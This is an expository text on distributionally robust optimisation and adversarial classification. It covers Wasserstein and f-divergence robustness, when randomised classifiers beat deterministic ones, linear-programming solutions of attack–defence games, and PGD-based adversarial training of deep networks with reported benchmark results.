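The derivative is $z-4(z-3)$, which is zero at $z=4$, and the second derivative is $-3$, so this is the maximum. For any $\gamma$ above 1, the adversary moves to $3\gamma/(\gamma-1)$, which is 6 for $\gamma=2$ and about 3.03 for $\gamma=100$. If $\gamma$ is below 1, the objective grows without limit as $z$ moves in either direction, so it has no maximum. At $\gamma=1$ the objective is the line $3z-4.5$, which has no maximum either.

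In this example, the penalty also yields a guarantee for a fixed radius. At $z=4$ the loss is 8 and the transport cost is 1/2, so the penalised value is $8-4\cdot\frac12=6$. Adding back $\gamma\rho$ with $\rho=1/2$ gives 8, so by duality no distribution with an average transport cost of at most 1/2 has an expected loss above 8.

To train a network, the learner draws an example, finds its worst change by gradient ascent, takes one gradient step on the parameters at the changed input, and repeats. When $\gamma>L$, the worst change is unique and moves gradually as the parameters change. If the loss is convex in the parameters, the method converges to the optimum of the penalised problem at a rate of $1/\sqrt T$, where $T$ is the number of steps. For neural networks, the average squared gradient shrinks at the same rate, down to a floor that depends on how accurately the learner solves the inner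 problem. The method can solve the inner problem to any accuracy, but the outer problem remains about as hard as ordinary training. Each run took 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training.

Sinha and colleagues prove that the worst expected loss within $\rho$ of the true distribution is at most $\gamma\rho$, plus the average of $\phi_\gamma$ on the training data, plus a term of order $1/\sqrt n$. This bound holds with high probability for every $\rho$ at once. They concede that the $1/\sqrt n$ term may be too large for security-critical uses, but the bound holds without it on a given set of test inputs. For one test input and the logarithmic loss, a value of $\gamma\rho+\phi_\gamma$ below $\log 2\approx0.69$ certifies that the network assigns the correct class a probability above one half after any change with cost at most $\rho$.

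### Small shifts and smooth networks

A large $\gamma$ makes the inner problem easy by keeping the adversary close to the data. With half the squared Euclidean distance as the cost, strong concavity implies that the worst change to $z_i$ has length at most

$$\frac{\|\nabla_z\ell(\theta;z_i)\|}{\gamma-L}.$$

In the example, the gradient and $\gamma-L$ are both 3, so the move is exactly 1. For very small shifts, robust training is close to penalising the loss's sensitivity to the input. *Scenario-based Regularization* (2025) uses this connection as its main analytical tool.

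How large $\gamma$ must be depends on the network. The known upper bounds on $L$ multiply together the largest factors by which each layer can stretch distances. For ten layers that can each double a distance, the bound of Sinha and colleagues exceeds a million. The true $L$ may be far smaller, but the learner can rely only on a proven bound.

Networks built from the *ReLU*, a popular function that replaces negative numbers with zero, are not smooth. The gradient can jump at the function's kink at zero, so no finite $L$ exists and no penalty guarantees concavity. Sinha and colleagues, building on earlier work, prove that finding the worst change within a box is NP-hard for such networks. They recommend smooth alternatives such as the exponential linear unit, which replaces the kink with a curve.

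The theory does not cover most of their experiments. On handwritten digits they used a smooth network, but their $\gamma$ was too small to guarantee concavity. The objective was still strongly concave for 98% of the training examples. Every method they compared had more than 99% accuracy on clean test images. Their method resisted small attacks better than the other adversarial training methods, but it did worse against large ones.

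They did satisfy the condition in one test on photographs of 120 dog breeds. Their bound for the whole network was too large to be useful, so they let the adversary change the features computed by a fixed network and trained only a small smooth classifier on top. They set $\gamma$ to $10^5$, above the bound of 822.5 for that classifier. When they trained the whole network against changes to the pixels, with $\gamma=1$, the network was competitive with other methods but had no guarantee.

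In a control task, a controller had to balance a pole on a cart for up to 400 steps, under physical conditions that differed from those in training.

| Change after training | Steps, ordinary training | Steps, robust training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pole twice as heavy | 150 | 334 |
| Pole half as long | 245 | 400 |
| Gravity five times as strong | 190 | 399 |

The penalty version is still used. *Promoting Ensemble Diversity with Interactive Bayesian Distributional Robustness for Fine-tuning Foundation Models* (2025) uses it as background for adapting large pre-trained models.

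### When the robust classifier is the ordinary one

Another family of sets uses *f-divergences*, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measure how far the ratio of two probability densities strays from 1. The adversary can then reweight the examples, but it cannot move them or create new ones. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018) argue in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* that training against this adversary often achieves nothing for classification.

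Their argument is simplest for the count of errors. Every example has a loss of 0 or 1, so the adversary shifts as much weight as it can from the correct examples to the wrong ones, and the result depends only on the share $e$ of wrong ones. For the Pearson divergence, where the average of $(q/p-1)^2$ may be at most $\delta$, the worst-case error rate is

$$e+\sqrt{\delta\,e(1-e)}$$

until it reaches 1. With $\delta=0.5$, an ordinary error rate of 10% becomes 31%, and 20% becomes 48%. The classifier with the fewest ordinary errors therefore also has the lowest worst-case error, and the learner might as well have ignored the adversary.

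Using a surrogate loss does not fix the method. Hu and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and no restriction on the classifier, the robust problem for common surrogates has a solution that makes the same predictions as the best ordinary classifier. With limited data and differentiable models, any stationary point of the robust problem is also a stationary point of ordinary training with a steeper loss. A steeper loss can change the classifier, but mainly by making it more sensitive to outliers.

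Their own remedy is to restrict the adversary further. The learner sorts the training data into groups, for example by class or by where the data came from, and the adversary may change only the proportions of the groups. On the adult data set, with the two classes as groups, the ordinary classifier had an error rate of 15.3%, which rose to 30.4% under the worst change in proportions. Unrestricted reweighting in training gave almost the same figures, 15.4% and 30.4%. Training against changes in the group proportions gave 18.7% and 19.1%. This approach beat the ordinary classifier under the worst change in 11 of 12 comparisons, though it was usually less accurate when the proportions stayed the same. It protects only against shifts anticipated in the choice of groups.

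The objection is also narrower than the paper's title suggests. Hu and colleagues accept that reweighting can give real robustness in regression, where the learner trains and tests with the same loss. Other researchers use divergence sets that shrink as the sample grows, to allow for chance fluctuations. They want a classifier that does well on the training distribution, so it is not a failure if the method returns one. The proof also doesn't carry over to Wasserstein sets, where the adversary can move examples. Two classifiers with equal error rates can differ in how far their correctly classified examples lie from the boundary, and the adversary exploits that difference.

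### Shifts and attacks together

Models trained against attacks on single inputs tend to overfit, so that they resist attacks much better on the training examples than on new ones. Selvi and colleagues therefore combine the two adversaries for logistic regression. One shifts the distribution by up to $\rho$, and the other then changes each input by up to $\varepsilon$. The second attack has the closed form for linear models, and the resulting loss is still convex with a slope of at most 1 in the margin, so the 2015 reformulation applies again. With fixed labels and the same norm for both adversaries, the learner minimises

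$$\rho\,\|w\|_*+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\log\big(1+e^{-m_i+\varepsilon\|w\|_*}\big).$$

The norm term for the distribution shift appears outside the loss, while the one for the attack appears inside it. Selvi and colleagues also allow labels to change, and a standard solver can solve the resulting problem in polynomial time for the usual norms.

The problem becomes harder, though, if the learner has a second, related data set and requires the adversary's distribution to lie close to both. Selvi and colleagues prove that this version is NP-hard even with one example in each data set. The adversary now maximises a convex loss minus two distance penalties with different centres. With one penalty, moving an example gains the adversary nothing once the penalty per unit of distance reaches $\|w\|_*$, but that rule is no longer enough to find the worst case. Selvi and colleagues instead solve a convex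 approximation that never understates it.

They tested the methods on distinguishing handwritten ones from sevens, using 1,000 training images and a second set from other writers. The table gives error rates on test images.

| Attack | Ordinary | Robust to attacks | Robust to attacks and shifts | The same, with the second data set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.55% | 1.55% | 0.64% | 0.53% |
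| Euclidean length up to 128/255 | 99.93% | 3.36% | 2.40% | 2.12% |
| Each pixel by up to 8/255 | 100% | 2.60% | 2.20% | 1.95% |

Nearly all the protection against the two strong attacks comes from modelling the attack. Adding the shift gives a smaller but consistent improvement, which also appeared on all ten other data sets. The learner in these experiments knew the attack's norm and strength in advance.

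Other recent results stay close to linear models. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) describes Wasserstein problems as generally tractable when the loss and the penalty that replaces the adversary are both convex. It describes the rest as nested problems that need special structure. *Representation-Aware Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) obtains tractable versions of linear regression and binary classification for transport costs that can be infinite in some directions. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Risk-Sensitive Estimation via Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) reduces a problem about the largest estimation errors to a semidefinite programme, but only for estimators that are linear plus a constant, and leaves neural networks to future work. *First-Order Methods for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Constrained Optimization*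 (Villuendas, Besançon and Malick, 2026) handles constraints on the learner's decision by smoothing the adversary's problem, so its method minimises a modified objective.

When the loss counts errors instead of using a surrogate, the adversary's best strategy is to push examples across the boundary, nearest first, until the budget runs out. The adversary can move a fraction of an example, so no knapsack problem arises. But *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) notes that this strategy requires the distance from each example to the nearest misclassified input, which can be difficult to compute exactly for a nonlinear classifier.

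## Classifiers that randomise

An adversary who splits the probability of one example between several destinations is in effect randomising its attack. The learner can randomise too. It fixes a mixed strategy, a probability distribution $\mu$ over classifiers, and draws a fresh classifier for each input. The adversary knows $\mu$ and every classifier in it, but not which one will come up. Write $h(x)$ for the label that classifier $h$ gives to $x$. With errors counted directly, the robust risk of the mixture is

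$$R(\mu)=\mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x'\in\Delta(x)}\ \Pr_{h\sim\mu}\big(h(x')\ne y\big)\Big].$$

The number of errors is neither convex nor continuous in a model's parameters, but the expected number is linear in each player's probabilities, as in the two-filter game. The minimax theorem's convexity conditions therefore hold without any assumption about the classifiers, and only its technical conditions still need to be checked.

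*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) gives conditions under which the min-max equals the max-min and the adversary has an optimal strategy. The loss must be non-negative, bounded and measurable, and where it jumps as the input changes, it must take the higher value. The count of errors meets these conditions if the classifier's scores are continuous and ties count as mistakes.

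The learner can get arbitrarily close to the optimum but may not reach it. Meunier and colleagues show that an exact optimum exists if the parameter set is compact and the loss takes the lower value wherever it jumps as the parameters change. The count of errors generally doesn't meet the second condition. With finitely many classifiers, an exact equilibrium always exists.

### Three classes at the corners of a triangle

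Suppose the data consist of three equally likely points, A, B and C, each the only example of its class. They form an equilateral triangle with sides of $1.9\varepsilon$, and the adversary can move an input by a Euclidean distance of up to $\varepsilon$. The midpoint of each side is $0.95\varepsilon$ from both ends, so the adversary can reach it from either one. The centre of the triangle is $1.9\varepsilon/\sqrt3\approx1.10\varepsilon$ from each corner, and every other point is farther than that from at least one corner, so no input is within reach of all three classes.

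A deterministic classifier has to give the midpoint of AB a single label, so it misclassifies at least one of A and B if the adversary moves that point there. The same holds for the other two sides, so the classifier can protect at most one class, and its error is at least 2/3. Always answering "A" achieves this bound.

A learner can do better by randomising. Where the balls of A and B overlap, it answers A or B with probability 1/2 each, and it treats the other two overlaps in the same way. In the rest of each ball, it gives the only possible label. No attack succeeds more than half the time, so the error is 1/2.

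No other mixture improves on this, because the adversary can send half of each class's probability to the midpoint of each adjoining side. Every midpoint then receives equal amounts from two classes, so any classifier, randomised or not, is wrong there at least half the time. The two strategies form a saddle point with value 1/2.

The adversary must also randomise to achieve this when it moves first. If it commits to a single destination for each class, it can at best bring two classes together, and the learner can then reply with an error of only 1/3. If the learner publishes its mixture first, the adversary can reply without randomising.

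The value of 1/2 also assumes that the adversary gets one attempt per input. If it can submit the same altered input five times and the learner flips the coin again each time, at least one attempt succeeds with probability $1-1/32$, or about 97%. Repeated attempts would still fail against the deterministic classifier on the one class it protects.

### How much a mixture can gain

Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, turn this kind of argument into a general calculation for data with finitely many points. Let $\omega_i$ be the probability of example $i$, and let $q_i$ be the probability that the learner labels it correctly under the worst attack. Now take any group $e$ of examples from different classes whose balls share a point. The adversary can move any member of the group to that point, where the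 learner's probabilities for the different labels add up to at most 1. The best mixture therefore solves

$$\max_q\ \sum_i\omega_iq_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{i\in e}q_i\le1\ \text{ for every such group } e,\qquad 0\le q_i\le1.$$

The lowest robust error is 1 minus this maximum, which a learner that mixes classifiers can find by solving a linear programme. A deterministic learner must set every $q_i$ to 0 or 1, which turns the problem into *set packing*, and that is NP-hard in general. Randomising therefore makes the optimum easier to compute, and it also lowers the error.

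In the triangle, setting every $q_i$ to 1/2 gives an accuracy of 1/2, while restricting each $q_i$ to 0 or 1 gives at most 1/3. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues call the difference between the optimal deterministic and randomised errors the *randomisation gap*. Their example is a ring of five classes in which each ball overlaps only its two neighbours. A deterministic learner can protect only two classes, for an error of 3/5, while the mixture again achieves an error of 1/2.

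The coin lowers the error only when the triangle's sides are between about $1.73\varepsilon$ and $2\varepsilon$ long. If they are shorter, all three balls share a point and the error is 2/3 with or without the coin. If they are longer, no balls overlap and the error is zero. The benefit grows with the number of classes. If $K$ classes are all $1.9\varepsilon$ apart, which takes $K-1$ dimensions, the best deterministic error is $1-1/K$, while the mixture's error stays at 1/2. With ten classes, the errors are 90% and 50%. The gap approaches 1/2 as $K$ grows, as it does in several families of data described by Gnecco Heredia and colleagues.

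They prove that the gap is zero unless the data contain at least one of three patterns:

- a ring of four or more examples in which only neighbours conflict;
- the reverse of such a ring, with conflicts and non-conflicts exchanged;
- a group in which every pair conflicts but which has no point common to all its balls, as in the triangle.

These patterns are necessary for randomising to help, but not sufficient. In a ring of four, the deterministic learner can protect two opposite classes, which matches the mixture's error of 1/2. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues expect that no sufficient condition can be checked in polynomial time.

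Under the maximum norm, which is common for attacks on images, the balls are boxes. Boxes that overlap in pairs always share a point, so the triangle cannot occur, but a ring of five still can.

### With two classes the coin adds nothing

*On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues, 2023) shows that when there are two classes, for any probabilistic classifier, some deterministic classifier does at least as well.

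To see why, let $p(x)$ be the probability that the randomised classifier answers $+1$ at $x$. Draw a threshold $t$ uniformly between 0 and 1, and let a deterministic classifier answer $+1$ wherever $p(x)>t$. Suppose the lowest value of $p$ within the adversary's reach of a positive example is 0.7. The adversary can then fool the deterministic classifier for 30% of thresholds, and the strongest attack on the randomised classifier also succeeds 30% of the time. The same reasoning applies to negative examples, using the highest value of $p$. The robust risk of the randomised classifier is therefore the average robust risk of the thresholded classifiers, so at least one of them does no worse than the randomised one. The argument fails for the triangle because three labels don't lie on a single scale.

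It also fails if the learner isn't allowed to use the thresholded classifier. Meunier and colleagues give an example on a line, with all the negative points at 0 and the positive points split evenly between $-1$ and $1$. The classes are equally likely, and the adversary can move an input by up to 1. One classifier answers $+1$ to the right of $1/2$, and another answers $+1$ to the left of $-1/2$. Each alone has a robust risk of 1, and choosing between them with a fair coin lowers the risk to 3/4. But a classifier that always answers $+1$ is wrong only on the negative points, for a risk of 1/2, so randomising helps only a learner who is restricted to the first two classifiers.

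The lowest possible robust error for two equally likely classes has an explicit formula. Arjun Bhagoji, Daniel Cullina and Prateek Mittal derived it from optimal transport in 2019, as did Muni Sreenivas Pydi and Varun Jog. If $P_+$ and $P_-$ are the distributions of the two classes, the formula is

$$\frac12\Big(1-\min_{\pi}\ \Pr_{(x,x')\sim\pi}\big(\|x-x'\|>2\varepsilon\big)\Big),$$

where $\pi$ ranges over the transport plans from $P_+$ to $P_-$. As in the Wasserstein distance, the plan minimises a cost, but here a move costs 1 if it is longer than $2\varepsilon$ and nothing otherwise. The best plan therefore pairs as many positive and negative examples within $2\varepsilon$ of each other as it can. The adversary moves both members of a pair to the point halfway between them, where every classifier gets one of the two wrong. If 30% of the examples can be paired in this way, the lowest robust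 error is 15%. On the line just described every positive example is within distance 2 of every negative one, so the formula gives 1/2.

For finite data, the formula follows from the linear programme above. With two classes, every conflict joins a positive example to a negative one, and for such graphs the programme always has a solution in which each $q_i$ is 0 or 1.

*Existence and Minimax Theorems for Adversarial Surrogate Risks in Binary Classification* (Frank and Niles-Weed, 2022) restates a 2021 theorem of Pydi and Jog. If both classes have probability densities and the learner may use any measurable function, the error rate under optimal play is the same whichever player moves first. Both players also have optimal strategies that don't randomise. The learner can use a single classifier, and the adversary can move each input to a single point.

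Frank and Niles-Weed extend the result to surrogate losses and drop the requirement of densities. The loss has to be non-negative, never increase with the margin, approach zero for large margins, and take the lower value at any jump. It need not be convex. Under these assumptions they prove three things:

- The min-max equals the max-min.
- The adversary has an optimal attack and the learner an optimal score function, though the scores may be infinite at some inputs.
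- Every optimal attack is a best attack on every optimal score function, and every optimal score function minimises the ordinary loss on the attacked data.

They also show that one attack can be optimal for all these losses at once, and suggest this could explain why changes designed to fool one network often fool another. That is plausible for networks close to the optimum, but the theorem assumes the learner can use any measurable function, and a trained network may be far from the best one. The theorem also doesn't show how to compute the attack, which Frank and Niles-Weed describe as an open problem.

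### Results that seem to conflict

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, also study two classes and let the learner use the sign of any continuous function. Yet they prove that the game has no pure equilibrium and that a suitable mixture beats every deterministic classifier. Their game differs in that it penalises the adversary for its changes, by either $\lambda$ for each unit of probability it moves or $\lambda$ times the average distance.

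An adversary that is penalised for every change moves an input only if doing so flips the decision. Suppose the penalty depends on the amount of probability moved. The adversary then moves all the positive examples within $\varepsilon$ of the boundary across it. Only negative examples remain in the strip they came from, so the learner's best response is to predict $-1$ there. That changes the boundary, and the old attack is no longer optimal.

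Without the penalty, the adversary can make pointless moves. Pinot and colleagues illustrate this with two bell curves on a line. The adversary shifts every input towards the boundary by the full $\varepsilon$, whether or not the shift will change the decision. Both curves move inwards by the same amount, the best boundary stays where it was, and neither player can gain by deviating. They call this equilibrium trivial and pathological, because no real attacker would alter every image to no effect. The equilibrium that Balcan and colleagues found for linear models is similar, since the adversary there also shifts features even when this will not change the decision.

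The penalty for moving inputs also explains why mixing helps. Suppose the penalty is $\lambda=0.3$. The learner uses its original classifier 80% of the time and a second classifier, trained on the optimal attack against the first, the other 20%. An attack that fools only the first classifier now earns the adversary $0.8-0.3=0.5$, instead of the 0.7 it would earn if the learner always used that classifier. An attack that fools only the second succeeds 20% of the time, which is too little to offset the penalty, so the adversary doesn't make it. Without the penalty, the adversary would make both attacks.

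| Result | Classes | Classifiers allowed | Changes cost the adversary something | Equilibrium |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pinot and colleagues | Two | Signs of continuous functions | Yes | No pure one |
| Pydi and Jog | Two, with densities | All measurable functions | No | Pure |
| Balcan and colleagues | Two | Linear, with the hinge loss | No | Pure |
| Meunier and colleagues | Any number | Any family that meets the conditions on the loss | No | Mixed, at least approximately |
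| The triangle | Three | All | No | Mixed only |

The theorems are consistent with each other, but Pinot and colleagues go further than their theorem supports when they conclude that no deterministic classifier can be robust to every attack. Some deterministic classifier may still have the lowest worst-case risk of all deterministic ones, since a min-max solution need not be part of an equilibrium.

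### Choosing between two given classifiers

In practice a learner usually has a few trained models and wants to know whether to mix them. For two models, *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) gives an exact answer. Let $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ be their robust errors, and let $r$ be the share of examples on which the adversary can fool either model but cannot fool both with the same change. If the learner uses the first model with probability $\alpha$, the attack on such an example succeeds with probability $\max(\alpha,1-\alpha)$. On every other example the probability is 0, 1, $\alpha$ or $1-\alpha$. The total is made of straight lines with a single kink at $\alpha=1/2$, so the lowest point is at 0, 1/2 or 1. The learner should flip a fair coin or use one model alone. The coin gives

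$$\frac{\eta_1+\eta_2-r}{2},$$

which beats both models exactly when $r>|\eta_1-\eta_2|$. With robust errors of 40% and 46% and $r=20\%$, the coin brings the error down to 33%.

This casts doubt on an early experimental success. Pinot and colleagues trained a mixture of two networks, with weights of 80% and 20%, on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Its accuracy was 55% under a strong gradient-based attack and 80% on clean images, compared with 42% and 83% for a single network trained on attacked images. But the risk is linear in $\alpha$ between $\alpha=1/2$ and $\alpha=1$, so if these weights beat the first network alone against the worst attack, equal weights would do better still. The search may have settled on 20% because the attack missed the worst changes. In 2022 Hassan Dbouk and Naresh Shanbhag designed a stronger attack on such mixtures and concluded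 that the mixtures were more vulnerable than single adversarially trained networks.

Some applications need the same answer every time. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) makes a randomised classifier deterministic by drawing several copies of its randomness in advance and taking a majority vote. The number of copies only has to grow with the logarithm of the number of options the adversary has, and the adversarial loss stays closely related to that of the randomised classifier. The two losses can't always be equal, because every deterministic classifier has an error of at least 2/3 on the triangle.

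### Solving the game by linear programming

If the learner has a finite list of defences and the adversary a finite list of attacks, the game is a table. Let $R_{da}$ be the accuracy of defence $d$ under attack $a$. The learner chooses a probability $\lambda_d$ for each defence and solves

$$\max_{\lambda,\,r}\ r\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_d\lambda_dR_{da}\ge r\ \text{ for every attack } a,\qquad \lambda_d\ge0,\quad\sum_d\lambda_d=1.$$

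Suppose one defence has accuracies of 50% and 80% under two attacks, and another has 90% and 30%. Using the first with probability 2/3 and the second with probability 1/3 gives an expected accuracy of 63.3% under both attacks, while the better single defence guarantees only 50%. The dual of the linear programme gives the adversary's best mixture of attacks.

Rathbun, Mahmood and colleagues (2022), in *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning*, build such tables for CIFAR-10 and for Tiny ImageNet, a harder set of photographs. Their defences include random image transformations, adversarially trained networks and networks with unusual architectures. Changes designed for one defence fooled the others only about 22% of the time on average, so choosing among the defences at random could help the learner. The learner can also combine several defences by a vote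 and treat each combination as one row of the table. In another version, it may reject an input when the vote has no clear winner.

| Accuracy under the strongest attack tested | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best single defence | 45% | 11% |
| Mixture | 63% | 24.5% |
| Mixture that can reject inputs | 82.3% | 57.4% |

The last row counts a rejected attack as a success for the learner. Allowing rejection lowers accuracy on clean images from 96.2% to 82.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 72.6% to 67.3% on Tiny ImageNet.

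The linear programme solves the table exactly, but the table lists only attacks that Rathbun and colleagues implemented. A better attack would add a column that could lower the value. They also measure robustness as accuracy under the worst single attack on the whole data set. An adversary who picks the best attack on the list for each image would do at least as much damage.

An adversary who chooses separately for each input still leads to a linear programme. Given $L$ classifiers $h_1,\dots,h_L$ and $N$ examples, the learner solves

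$$\min_{\lambda,\,t}\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^Nt_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad t_i\ge\sum_{k=1}^L\lambda_k\,\mathbf 1\{h_k(x')\ne y_i\}\ \text{ for every } x'\in\Delta(x_i),$$

where the $\lambda_k$ are again probabilities and $\mathbf 1\{\cdot\}$ is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. This programme is *semi-infinite*, because it has finitely many variables but infinitely many constraints, one for each permitted change. In its dual, the adversary chooses a probability distribution over the changes to each example. Meunier and colleagues' theorem guarantees that the two problems have the same value.

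One way to find the best mixture is to start with a few attacks, find the best mixture against them, add the worst attack on that mixture, and repeat. The current mixture's risk against the listed attacks is a lower bound on the optimum, and its full robust risk is an upper bound, so the gap between them limits how far the mixture can be from optimal. When the loss counts errors, a change to an example matters only through which of the $L$ classifiers it fools, so each example has at most $2^L$ distinct constraints. But finding the worst attack on a mixture is usually NP-hard, and without that attack the upper bound is not valid.

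Meunier and colleagues' first algorithm assumes a method that finds the worst attack approximately, with an error of at most $\delta$ in each classifier's expected loss. It attacks the current mixture, takes a small step away from the classifiers with high losses, and repeats. If no loss exceeds $M$, the best mixture after $T$ steps is within

$$2\delta+\frac{2M\sqrt L}{\sqrt T}$$

of the optimum. With four classifiers and $M=1$, it takes 1,600 steps to bring the second term down to 0.1.

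Their second algorithm replaces the maximum over changes with a smooth average over $m$ random changes, giving more weight to those with higher losses. The new objective is convex and smooth, so an accelerated gradient method shrinks the gap to its minimum in proportion to $1/T^2$ over $T$ steps. But the bound on the sampling error contains the factor $e^{M/\alpha}/\sqrt m$, where $\alpha$ is the smoothing parameter. For $M=1$ and $\alpha=0.1$, the numerator is about 22,000, so bringing the factor down to 1 takes hundreds of millions of samples per example.

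For deep networks they instead use a heuristic that trains the networks and their probabilities in turn. On CIFAR-10, the resulting mixtures had robust accuracy a little over one percentage point higher than that of a single adversarially trained network. Training took about four times as long with two networks and twelve times as long with four.

If the learner may use any classifier and there are more than two classes, the adversary's side of the problem becomes a *multimarginal* transport problem. Nicolás García Trillos, Matt Jacobs and Jakwang Kim introduced this formulation in 2022. The adversary gathers examples at common points in groups with at most one example from each class, instead of in pairs of one positive and one negative example. The learner can be right about only one member of each group, and the adversary chooses how much probability to assign to each group to minimise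 the learner's total accuracy. In the triangle, it assigns 1/6 to each of the three pairs, and the accuracy is 1/2.

A linear programme over these groups takes time polynomial in their number, but their number can grow exponentially with the number of classes. With 1,000 examples per class, there are about a billion possible groups for three classes and about $10^{30}$ for ten, although only those whose balls share a point matter. *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-Class Classification with a Test-Time Attacker* uses the same graph of conflicts to find the lowest possible robust error on any finite data set, and describes the full calculation as computationally prohibitive. A faster calculation considers only pairs. This drops constraints on the learner, so it may understate the lowest possible error but never overstates it. For any triangle with sides up to $2\varepsilon$ it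 gives 1/2, which is correct when all sides are $1.9\varepsilon$ but too low when they are $1.5\varepsilon$, where the true value is 2/3.

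## Adversarial training of deep networks

Nobody has a formula for the worst attack on a deep network, and the robust risk is not convex in the network's parameters. The learner can still use gradients to approximate solutions to both the inner maximisation and the outer minimisation. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, did this for image classifiers, and their method became the standard form of *adversarial training*. They used the robust optimisation problem directly, with a ball in the maximum norm as the perturbation set and *cross-entropy* as the loss. Cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. With two classes it is the logistic loss. They call the min-max a saddle point problem, but they seek a low robust risk and do not try to find an equilibrium.

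### Gradient ascent for the attack, gradient descent for the network

The adversary starts from a random permitted change $\delta$, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and takes a step that raises the loss. If the step leads outside the perturbation set, the adversary returns to the nearest permitted point, an operation written $\Pi$, and then repeats the process:

$$\delta\ \leftarrow\ \Pi\Big(\delta+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta\,\ell(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)\big)\Big).$$

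The adversary uses *projected gradient ascent* on the loss, which most papers call PGD, for projected gradient descent on the negative of the loss. Colour values in the CIFAR-10 photographs run from 0 to 255, and Mądry and colleagues let the adversary change each value by up to 8. If a value was originally 100 and has reached 107, a step of size 2 would take it to 109, so the adversary clips it to 108, the upper limit.

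The step uses only the sign of each derivative because that gives the steepest step under the maximum norm, as in the linear case. An older attack, the *fast gradient sign method*, takes a single step of size $\varepsilon$ from the original image. It would maximise the loss exactly if the loss were linear over the whole ball.

During training, the adversary takes seven steps of size 2 to attack each batch of images. The learner then takes one gradient step on the parameters, using the attacked images instead of the originals. Each update needs about eight gradient computations rather than one, but because the learner faces a new attack at every step, it avoids the main cause of the cycling in the linear game.

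The results for their larger CIFAR-10 network were as follows.

| Training | No attack | One-step attack | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| On one-step attacks | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| On seven-step PGD attacks | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

The middle row shows the danger of training on a weak attack. The network trained on one-step attacks classified images altered by such an attack more accurately than clean ones, yet seven steps of PGD fooled it every time. Mądry and colleagues explain that one-step attacks produce such a narrow range of changes that a network can overfit to them.

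Network size also mattered. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, small networks trained against PGD predicted the same class for every image, although ordinary training made them accurate. A larger network reached 98.8% accuracy on clean digits and 89.3% under the strongest attack tested, which could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its first layer used only 3 of its 32 filters, and these set low pixel values to zero, which removes small changes to dark pixels. When Mądry and colleagues built such features into networks by hand, without adversarial training, PGD made the networks misclassify every test image.

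### What random restarts can show

Gradient ascent may stop at a local maximum. To see how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of a few test images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, even though the maxima were about as far apart as random points in the ball and the loss dipped between them. They concluded that the inner problem is tractable for gradient-based methods, and conjectured that a network that resists PGD will resist any other gradient-based attack.

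The experiment is good evidence that more restarts will rarely find a much higher loss. It is weaker evidence about the global maximum, because every run uses the same kind of local information and could miss the same narrow peak, as the paper acknowledges. Small differences in loss can also decide whether an attack succeeds. On MNIST, accuracy under a 40-step attack fell from 93.2% with one starting point to 90.4% with 20.

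Different attacks can also give similar results because they all fail for the same reason. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, multiplied the scores of an ordinary text classifier by a large constant. This leaves its predictions unchanged but pushes the predicted probabilities so close to 0 or 1 that they hardly respond to changes in the input, and the attack needs those responses to guide its search. On film reviews, accuracy under a standard word-substitution attack seemed to rise from 20% to 59%. An attacker can undo this by rescaling the scores on its own copy of the model, searching for attacks there, and using them against the original, which brought accuracy back down to 20%.

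For this reason, researchers compare defences using standard collections of attacks. The public leaderboard RobustBench uses AutoAttack, which combines four attacks. According to the leaderboard's documentation, mirrored by Ecosyste.ms, models should not use randomness or an internal optimisation loop, because defences with these features often make gradient-based attacks harder without adding much real robustness. This excludes the randomised classifiers of game theory, regardless of their merits.

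*Initial Query*, on the website of the security researcher Nicholas Carlini, includes a copy of the CIFAR-10 table from about 2024. The best model in it has a robust accuracy of 71.07% and a clean accuracy of 93.27%, and the runner-up has a robust accuracy of 70.69%. Both results are for the same limit of 8 that Mądry and colleagues used, and both models trained on 50 million additional synthetic images, a thousand times the number in CIFAR-10's own training set. The leaderboard accepts new entries, so the present leader's accuracy may well be higher. This is a large improvement on 45.8% in 2017, particularly as AutoAttack is a harder test, but the best model in the table still failed on 29% of the images. These robust accuracies are also upper bounds on the true values, since a better attack could lower them.

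### Danskin's theorem

The learner holds the worst attack fixed when computing the gradient, even though that attack changes with $\theta$. A theorem that John Danskin published in the 1960s gives conditions under which this is correct.

The loss on one example is $g(\theta,\delta)$, and its worst case is $\phi(\theta)=\max_{\delta\in\Delta}g(\theta,\delta)$. Danskin's theorem requires the perturbation set $\Delta$ to be non-empty and compact. It also requires $g$ to be jointly continuous in $\theta$ and $\delta$ and differentiable in $\theta$ for every fixed $\delta$, with a gradient $\nabla_\theta g$ that is also jointly continuous. It does not require $g$ to be convex in $\theta$ or concave in $\delta$.

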